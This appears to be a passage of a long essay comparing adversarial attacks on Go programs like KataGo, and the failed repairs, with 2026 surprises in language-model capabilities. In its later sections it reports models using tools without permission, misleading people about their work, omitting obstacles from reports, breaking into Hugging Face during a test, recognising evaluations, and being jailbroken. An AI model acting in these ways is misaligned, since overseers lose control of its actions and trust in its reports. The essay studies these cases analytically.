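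Another participant in the February discussion was more pessimistic. If a convolutional network could not recognise rings in general, training might only teach it to avoid rings in the top left corner. An attacker would then build rings in the top right, and the network would learn to avoid those but forget how to avoid the ones in the top left. This cycle would continue around the four corners indefinitely.

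Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's repair and two of their own. The team, most of whom had worked on the original attack, gave several reasons to hope that Go programs could be made to resist attacks. They argued that the programs are far stronger than people, that an attacker can only play legal moves, and that resisting attacks does not require sacrificing ordinary strength, as it may in other fields. They added that nobody had designed KataGo to resist attacks, so some effort might help a lot. But the team published these reasons together with the negative results, so they are weak evidence of what the team had expected.

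### How to tell whether a repair worked

Tseng and colleagues judged the repaired programs by three standards. Under the first, a program fails if, at some point in a game, an ordinary skilled human player could take over and consistently do much better, on purpose and without hindsight. The player doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, because an imaginary observer who knows everything picks the moment.

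The second standard is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of its games against the program. For a 50% share, this can't be more than the program's own training took, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equal opponent. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the computing power it used, while a failed one may only mean that the researchers searched badly. Developers can therefore use such attacks to prove that a repair has failed, but not that it has worked.

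The third standard is how quickly a program overcomes an attack when it searches more before each move.

### Repair by hand-written positions

KataGo learns by playing itself, and rings almost never arise in those games. Wu at first started 0.08% of the games from positions he had written by hand, with a ring already on the board. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found new kinds of ring. The original attacker's win rate collapsed, but only after several hundred million training steps.

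Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired network of May 2023, and the attacker won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues continued with two later networks, which had received more than twice as much repair training. Every attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
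|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, "continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, "continuous" | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, "big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, "big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack relies on a rule against repeating positions rather than on rings, and uses a sequence players call "sending two, returning one". KataGo has a single stone stranded in the attacker's area. It needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, and the attacker captures both by placing one stone. Recapturing that stone would return the board to exactly how it was before KataGo added its second stone, which the positional superko rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, the attacker has time to make a second eye, which brings a large dead group back to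 life.

FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered the attacker two stones at move 206, when the gift did no harm, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344 a gift revived one of the attacker's groups, and at move 366 another gift on the other side of the board decided the game. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without that rule.

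The team found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to build rings, so that it would explore more widely. During training the attacker also learned to avoid losing by dragging games out to the move limit, which 59% of games reached at one point. Such games were first scored as losses, but the stalling stopped only after the team scored them as worse than any possible loss.

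Nobody had predicted the gift attack, and Wu's repair could hardly have prevented it because it targeted rings. When the researchers told Wu about the flaw, he checked earlier KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the flaw was older than the repair.

The repair's more serious failure was that cyclic attacks still worked. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. But the team then trained the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network further, against the May 2024 network. This used the equivalent of 293 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of what KataGo's training had used. It produced the big attacker, which builds a wider, oblong ring.

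The big attacker also did better against the December 2023 network than the continuous attacker, which the team had trained specifically to beat it. At 65,536 visits, the big attacker won 35% of games and the continuous attacker won 27%. The December network was therefore weaker than the continuous attacker's results had shown. The researchers suspect that the continuous attacker had, by chance, settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

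### Repair by repeated rounds

Tseng and colleagues next tried to anticipate new attacks. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. They started from the 2022 network, which had not been trained on rings. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The team used a far higher share of attack games than Wu had because they were willing to give up some general strength.

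The repair made the program weaker in ordinary play. When the final repaired program played the 2022 network it had started from, both with 4,096 visits, the older network won 66% of the games. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 115 points.

In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, usually winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included every earlier round. But new attackers kept finding different rings, varying their size, their place and especially the shape of the group inside. A person would hardly notice the differences and would defend the same way each time. The last attacker won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

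In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new attacker did poorly against any KataGo that used 16 or more visits. The ninth attacker beat the programs from all of those rounds, even when they used a lot of search, so the earlier attackers' failures did not show that the repair had worked. The researchers think those attackers had got stuck in training.

A company that releases a repaired program would face attackers that took no part in its tests. To imitate one, the team trained an attacker from the early version that had not learned to use rings, without using any programs from the intermediate rounds. It still learned a cyclic attack, in which it leaves many stones one move away from capture. It won 81% of games against the repaired program at 512 visits, after training with only 5% as much computing power. A second one, trained further from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% at the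 same setting.

Both attackers failed when the program searched more. The atari attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo with more search. The nine rounds had made the program harder to beat when it searched a lot, at least for a new attacker.

Attackers learn some tactics too odd for anyone to have thought of checking for them. In a game on FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training*, an attacker made its first real play at move 9. The team wasn't certain what this achieved, since KataGo's network takes in only the last five moves. Changing one setting that governs when KataGo passes was enough to defeat this attacker, but the researchers thought that training with the other setting would probably have produced a different attack.

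### Repair by a different kind of network

The third repair used a vision transformer to test Wu's explanation that convolutional networks miscount a ring's liberties because they pass information only between neighbouring points. The transformer uses attention, the method at the core of AlphaFold 2, which lets any part of the board exchange information with any other in one step.

When asked in February 2023 whether a transformer would do better, Wu wrote that he had "genuinely no idea" and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. FAR AI's researchers had more definite hopes. In *Beyond the Board*, they recall hypothesising that transformers might cope better with the attacks, but report that they "surprisingly" found the opposite. They wrote this after seeing the result, but it is fairly believable because they admit a wrong guess.

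The team had to build its own program because nobody had trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer. The program had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself. Training took 563 days of computing on one V100 processor, less than 2% of what KataGo's December 2023 network needed. The program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. With 32,768 visits it had an Elo rating of about 3,877, close to the best professionals, according to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*.

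It also played three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that Wu had taught KataGo to handle by adding positions to its training. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, and the program won. Three games are too few to show much about its strength, but the loss showed that an old flaw could return in a completely different network that had not trained on Wu's added positions.

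The transformer was also weak to rings. The original cyclic attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Even this low rate is significant because amateurs beat this attacker. After more training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at the same number of visits.

This attack took too much compute to meet the team's second standard. The extra training took about 410 days on one V100 processor, almost three quarters as long as the transformer's own training, and it started from an attacker that had already taken four times as much compute to train as the transformer. The result is strong evidence that the program evaluated rings incorrectly, but it doesn't show that an attacker with little compute could have exploited this from scratch.

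### What still might cause the weakness

The transformer result shows that convolution isn't a necessary cause of the weakness, though convolution may have contributed to KataGo's. The result casts doubt only on that part of Wu's explanation. He had also blamed the shortage of rings in the training games, and he had said that other kinds of network might have the same trouble.

Wu also stated the idea in a way that applies to any type of network. A network can count a group's liberties by counting the different empty points that touch it, or it can start at one stone, add up its liberties, and keep adding those of each neighbouring stone without going back the way it came. The second method needs less memory, because the network doesn't have to record which points it has already counted. The two methods give practically the same answer unless the group forms a large ring, which seldom happens.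 Training any network on ordinary games therefore does very little to favour the first method.

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. In the repeated rounds, 18% of the games were against an attacker that built rings, and the program still lost to rings with a slightly different shape inside. It seems to have learned to recognise particular shapes instead of the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. Deep learning in general may have this limitation.

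Tseng and colleagues point to self-play as a likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works well in those games, so nothing in its training corrects the flaws. Other methods might avoid this, such as training against a varied population of opponents or using DeepNash, the method DeepMind used to master the board game Stratego, but the paper leaves this for future work. If a superhuman Go program trained in such a way withstood new attackers, that would be good evidence that self-play was the cause.

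The attacks that rely less on rings may have another cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, who had earlier suspected convolution but conceded that this looked wrong, thought the gift and atari attacks worked by delaying the disaster. On this account, the network fails to detect the danger because it is too many moves ahead, and gives the important moves such low values that the search rarely examines them. If that is right, the network misses these attacks much as AlphaGo overlooked Lee Sedol's wedge, and more search should help, as it did against both.

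All of these explanations rest mainly on how the programs behave. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu wrote that the programs all share the same wrong generalisation about which groups are alive. A reader asked how he could know this without having examined the inside of the networks. Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in 2023 that it was probably not very hard to find out roughly why the cyclic attack works. She had not looked into the attack herself, and a group that had tried a related problem about liberties had made little progress. Nobody seems to have published a full account of the mechanism since.

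Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, a separate group's network that mixes convolution and attention. That group found that it misjudged fewer ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, though it still misjudged some, so attention may help a little.

### How much the repairs achieved

The repaired programs resist the attack that made the news. KataGo's later networks beat the original attacker every time, and FAR AI describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. The researchers concluded that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work if someone found a way to produce them with less computing power.

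The repairs also made new attacks less effective. The original attacker won 72% of games against the 2022 network even when KataGo used 10 million visits. The best attacker against the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits. But the computing power needed to train an attacker stayed similar relative to KataGo's, at about 10% in 2022 and 9% in 2024, if the computing power used for the earlier attackers is included.

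Some of the new attacks are much harder than others to carry out by hand. Pelrine won with the gift attack only when KataGo used one visit per move, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack at 512 visits, and he had to threaten a valuable capture elsewhere at the end so that KataGo would miss its last chance to save the ring. The big attack was much easier. He won with it on his third try against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and thought it would probably work at higher visit counts. These are single wins by one expert who had studied the attackers' games, so they show that a person can carry out the attacks but not how often a person would succeed.

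More search gave only limited protection. For comparison, the team measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. It needed more than that against the strongest attackers, although those attackers lose to amateurs in ordinary play. None of the three repaired programs met the human standard either, since a person who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring or keep the two stones.

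This weakness hardly matters to most people who use KataGo to study their games, since their opponents don't build rings on purpose. Wu had to weigh fixing it against the program's strength in ordinary play, which is what those users want. His repair met the goal he set in 2023, which was partial resistance.

### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with published attack results. KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks because they would first have had to adapt their software to a new version of KataGo.

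Training has continued since. In the release notes from May 2026, KataGo's developers still invite volunteers to donate computing time, and a later release of KaTrain, a program for practising against KataGo, includes KataGo 1.18.1. The larger change in 2026 is that KataGo itself now offers a transformer-based network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* promises customers stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei sells that analysis, and its claim is about ordinary games, in which rings are rare.

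FAR AI's experiment is a reason to doubt that the new type of network fixes the weakness by itself. The comparison is loose, though, because FAR AI's transformer was much weaker than KataGo and was trained without hand-written ring positions, which KataGo's training has included since 2022. If the pattern of 2023 and 2024 holds, the old attackers will fail against the new network, but a newly trained attacker will find a ring that works.

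## 2025 and 2026: whether language models surprise their developers in the same way

Companies that build language models rarely have a test as clear as a ring on a Go board. A language model can write essays, find faults in software and, as an agent with a browser and other tools, carry out long tasks by itself. Its developers can therefore misjudge both which tasks it can do and how well it does them.

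In most of the familiar stories about language models, nobody recorded an expectation before the result. Five cases from 2026 come close to having such a record, though in most of them it is a plan or a measurement rather than an explicit forecast.

### Hacking abilities that outran AISI's estimates

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models on hacking tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat that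 trend as well.

AISI kept the February estimate internal until May and warned that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction". It also couldn't tell how far the new models had exceeded the trend, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. As with AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, a perfect score gives only a lower limit on strength. AISI tested models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained and did not report what either company had expected, so although the result surprised outsiders, it doesn't show whether the developers were surprised.

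A test called Zero Energy gives better evidence of what AISI expected. It simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to obtain the scrambled copy of an administrator's password, with no hints about how. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 74%. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

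AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer" (Fakti, *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that no model had originally been expected to pass before 2027 (Metro Libre, *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*). Both men were speaking after the result, but AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, which it would hardly have done if it had expected a model to solve it at the first attempt. AISI had also been raising its forecasts all year, and progress still exceeded them (CursDeGuvernare, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*).

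A mistake in the test may explain part of the surprise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explained that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected systems earlier than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no security staff to notice an attack. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended real company.

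The day before AISI published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the most advanced models were improving much faster than anyone expected, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result of this test probably didn't surprise OpenAI, which had announced three months earlier that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks of this kind.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

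OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are under its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. The second criterion is close to what Zero Energy required. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been one level lower, at High.

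Twenty-five days later OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, much as the AlphaFold team had worried about its test proteins, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a single file.

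OpenAI seems to have foreseen that a Critical model would come, but to have misjudged when. It had defined the danger level in its framework and warned the public before it was sure. Its wording, "cannot rule out", is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 95% chance, so nobody can score it as a forecast, and OpenAI reached that conclusion by testing a model that already existed. On the same day, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its newly tightened security controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the evidence on Astra had "added urgency" to its safeguards work. A company that had expected a Critical model in August would probably have had the controls ready.

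OpenAI came closer to foresight in biology. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was adding as its models approached the High level, before any had reached it.

The security firm Irregular got more mixed results when it tested Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Yet it failed most of the challenges that Irregular graded medium or hard, and all of those in the top grade. These failures do not contradict OpenAI's rating, which depends on the most dangerous things a model can do, because a model that fails most challenges could still cause serious harm with a few successes.

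### The agents that Meta was waiting for

Disappointments are harder to document, because companies seldom announce them. On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least four months. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting (Paul and Rozen, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*). Zuckerberg recalled that executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when Meta planned its restructuring in January and February.

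That is a recollection, but Meta had acted on the optimism. In May it laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. This is good evidence that its leaders expected a lot from agents, although Zuckerberg also said they had worried about adapting too slowly. A company with that fear might reorganise even if it thought fast progress was only fairly likely.

It is less clear which agents disappointed Zuckerberg. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* described a shortfall in Meta's own agents, while Paul and Rozen described one in agents generally. If he meant Meta's, the company's reorganisation may have been partly to blame, since he admitted that it had not gone cleanly. In the same months, AISI found models exceeding its trend on hacking tasks. Both can be true, because AISI gave its models self-contained tasks with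 a clear goal, whereas an agent in a company has to fit in with other people's work. Zuckerberg also made a new forecast that Meta would see more significant benefits within three to six months, but he named no product or measure, so it will be hard to say whether he was right.

### A model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September after internal tests. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. The new model was meant to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reported that it sometimes went too far, trying to use a tool or service without permission, and that it was more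 likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had done.

Neither report includes a dated forecast by OpenAI for this model, but the company had published its view of the previous one. *Path to Astra* called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to do what its developers intended. To test this, OpenAI had given models very hard hacking problems and placed tempting targets nearby that they had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, gave 48% for Sol.) Anyone extrapolating from these results would have expected the next version to behave at least as well as Astra.

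The model was less reliable than OpenAI expected, but not less capable, and the persistence that made it more useful probably contributed to its overstepping. OpenAI found the problem before any customer did, which the KataGo team did not manage with rings. But OpenAI did not fully fix it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

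### The three kinds of system compared

| Question | Go programs | AlphaFold | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on one score? | Yes, games won, usually turned into an Elo rating | Yes, GDT_TS for single proteins | No, developers and outsiders use many tests, and models reach the top of some within months |
| What outside anchor fixes the system's strength? | Matches against professionals, of which there were few | About 90 unpublished laboratory structures per contest | Experts' working times, partly estimated, and simulated targets |
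| Is the task fixed? | Yes | Yes, though users found related uses after release | No, the same model writes, programs and attacks networks |
| Do flaws appear only under deliberate attack? | Often: large rings hardly ever arise in ordinary games | Seldom: ordinary use and testing exposed most of them | Some do, but models also overstep their permissions in ordinary tasks |
| Whom did the system surprise by doing more? | Professionals and, by the size of the winter's gain, the team | Other scientists, and the team itself in late 2019 | AISI, and OpenAI probably by the date |
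| Whom did it surprise by doing less? | Researchers and players who had trusted the programs | Some users, and the team when long chains collapsed | Meta's executives, and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra |

Having an outside standard to test against makes the most difference in practice. CASP's organisers can refresh their test every two years with structures that laboratories have newly solved. AISI has to build its own targets, and in one round of testing models used up targets that had taken five months to build. For its collection of shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on a little over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. If experts guess that a task takes eight hours when it would take four, AISI will overstate the model's progress, and no later event will correct the mistake as Lee's win corrected AlphaGo's self-play rating.

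Test conditions also matter more for language models than they did for AlphaGo, which played Lee with the hardware and time limits that DeepMind had prepared for. To keep models comparable, AISI's trend allows each one only 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI says this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, was the first model to solve the second of AISI's two earlier simulated networks, in three attempts out of ten. Any measure of a language model's ability therefore depends on the version, the budget and the tools.

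### OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the problem of selection

People remember AlphaGo and AlphaFold because they succeeded, which distorts any judgment of how well their developers foresaw the outcome. If a laboratory gives each of ten projects a 60% chance of success and only three succeed, its staff were overconfident, since they expected six successes. But someone who hears only about the three successes will think the staff were underconfident, because they gave just 60% to projects that all succeeded.

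OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, by playing against itself. In June 2018, when it was beating amateur teams, OpenAI announced that it aimed to beat top professionals at the game's world championship that August, with a limited choice of characters, but said it might not succeed. DeepMind never set a dated public target like this for AlphaFold. OpenAI missed its target when the program lost both its games at the championship. In April 2019 a later version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, although a few teams beat it more than once.

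OpenAI was right that the method could reach the top level, but the date it predicted was about eight months too early. If the company had stopped in 2018, the prediction would now look like a failure, and few people would discuss it.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind played those matches in private, as it had the match with Fan Hui, and announced them the following month. It seems to have published no forecast beforehand. In a live game at the announcement, one of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a newer version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. He kept sending a small force into AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar's army kept turning back to defend, so it never made the attack that might have won.

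DeepMind knew that self-play leaves weaknesses of that general kind at least a year before its researchers published their attack on AlphaZero. It trained AlphaStar in a league that included programs trained only to find and exploit the main agents' mistakes, which is the idea behind the adversarial policies that beat KataGo. By October 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, though some people could still beat it.

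Both systems fit the earlier pattern in which the developers know their program is strong and opponents find what it can't handle. But they are only a weak check on selection bias, because they are famous too. The projects that would correct the bias never reached a public match. One of them, DeepMind's attempt to teach a program to fold proteins by playing Foldit, is on record because a successful project replaced it.

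The language-model cases have a different bias. They come from news reports and company announcements, which rarely cover a model that does about what its developers expected. Five cases can show that surprises happen in both directions, and roughly who is surprised, but not how often language models surprise people.

### Whether the narrow record is reassuring

The story of AlphaGo and AlphaFold could be reassuring. Both results astonished the public, but DeepMind already had private measurements that pointed to them. OpenAI likewise knew about Astra's hacking ability before AISI found that Astra could solve Zero Energy. If developers regularly learn what they have built before anyone else can use it, they have time to restrict a dangerous ability, and outsiders' astonishment matters much less.

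The pattern is real, but DeepMind mostly knew about programs it had already trained, and the size of the gains had surprised its own teams. Testing a finished program is enough when harm can begin only at release, as with AlphaGo, which could only choose moves on a board. An agent that can use the internet can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but the incident shows that a developer may need to know about an ability before running the test that would reveal it.

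The time available has also varied widely. DeepMind had about a year between AlphaFold's good results and the public announcement. OpenAI had less than four weeks between its first warning about Astra and the start of the release, and spent part of that time building protections.

### Whether it is a warning

The same history supports a more pessimistic view. DeepMind knew that AlphaGo was strong, but not how strong it was or where it was weak, and KataGo's developers could not fully fix the ring flaw even after they knew about it.

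The same worry applies to OpenAI's tests of Astra. The company based its test with tempting targets on the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra passed it perfectly. Origo reports that in other simulated tests, AISI found that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, though it broke fewer restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's perfect score on a test built from a known failure resembles the results of KataGo's later networks against the original cyclic attacker, and new attackers still beat those networks.

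People also deliberately attack language models more often than Go programs. OpenAI tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules, and it refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI runs other checks on top of the model's refusals, so the true probability could be far lower. But attackers pick the attempts that work, so an average over a fixed set of prompts is as poor a guide to how a model will do against a determined attacker as KataGo's rating was to how it would do against the cyclic adversary.

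Developers can still anticipate some failures. DeepMind's teams could often say what kind of failure to expect, as they did with AlphaFold's limits and AlphaStar's league, but not where it would appear. Knowing the kind of failure is enough to justify keeping a human in charge or limiting access, even if it is not enough to fix the flaw in advance. Many of the flaws also did little damage, like the ring problem for KataGo's ordinary users.

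### Whether it transfers at all

A sceptic would say that both systems had a fixed goal and a known way to tell success from failure, so they are a poor guide to models that have neither. AlphaGo could surprise people only by being better at Go, and AlphaFold's unplanned uses, such as finding disordered regions, all concerned the shapes of proteins. AISI had never seen a model in its simulated networks form hypotheses, run experiments and build its own tools as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for the ability to improve AI systems, and AlphaGo could not have shown anything comparable by playing Go.

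This is a good argument against taking comfort from the narrow cases, but a weaker one against the warning. If a program can play a game with complete, simple rules better than any human and still misjudge something that beginners understand, there is no reason to expect fewer such mistakes in a less clearly defined task. However, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the ring problem. Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have different weaknesses, and possibly fewer of the kind that comes from never meeting an unfamiliar opponent.

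Test results are also less trustworthy for language models than they were for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, because a language model may recognise that it is being tested. AlphaFold could not tell a CASP protein from any other, so it worked the same way in the contest as in a biologist's laboratory. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, records more signs of "evaluation awareness" than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model more often appeared to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developers have to guess from their results before release how it will behave the rest of the time.
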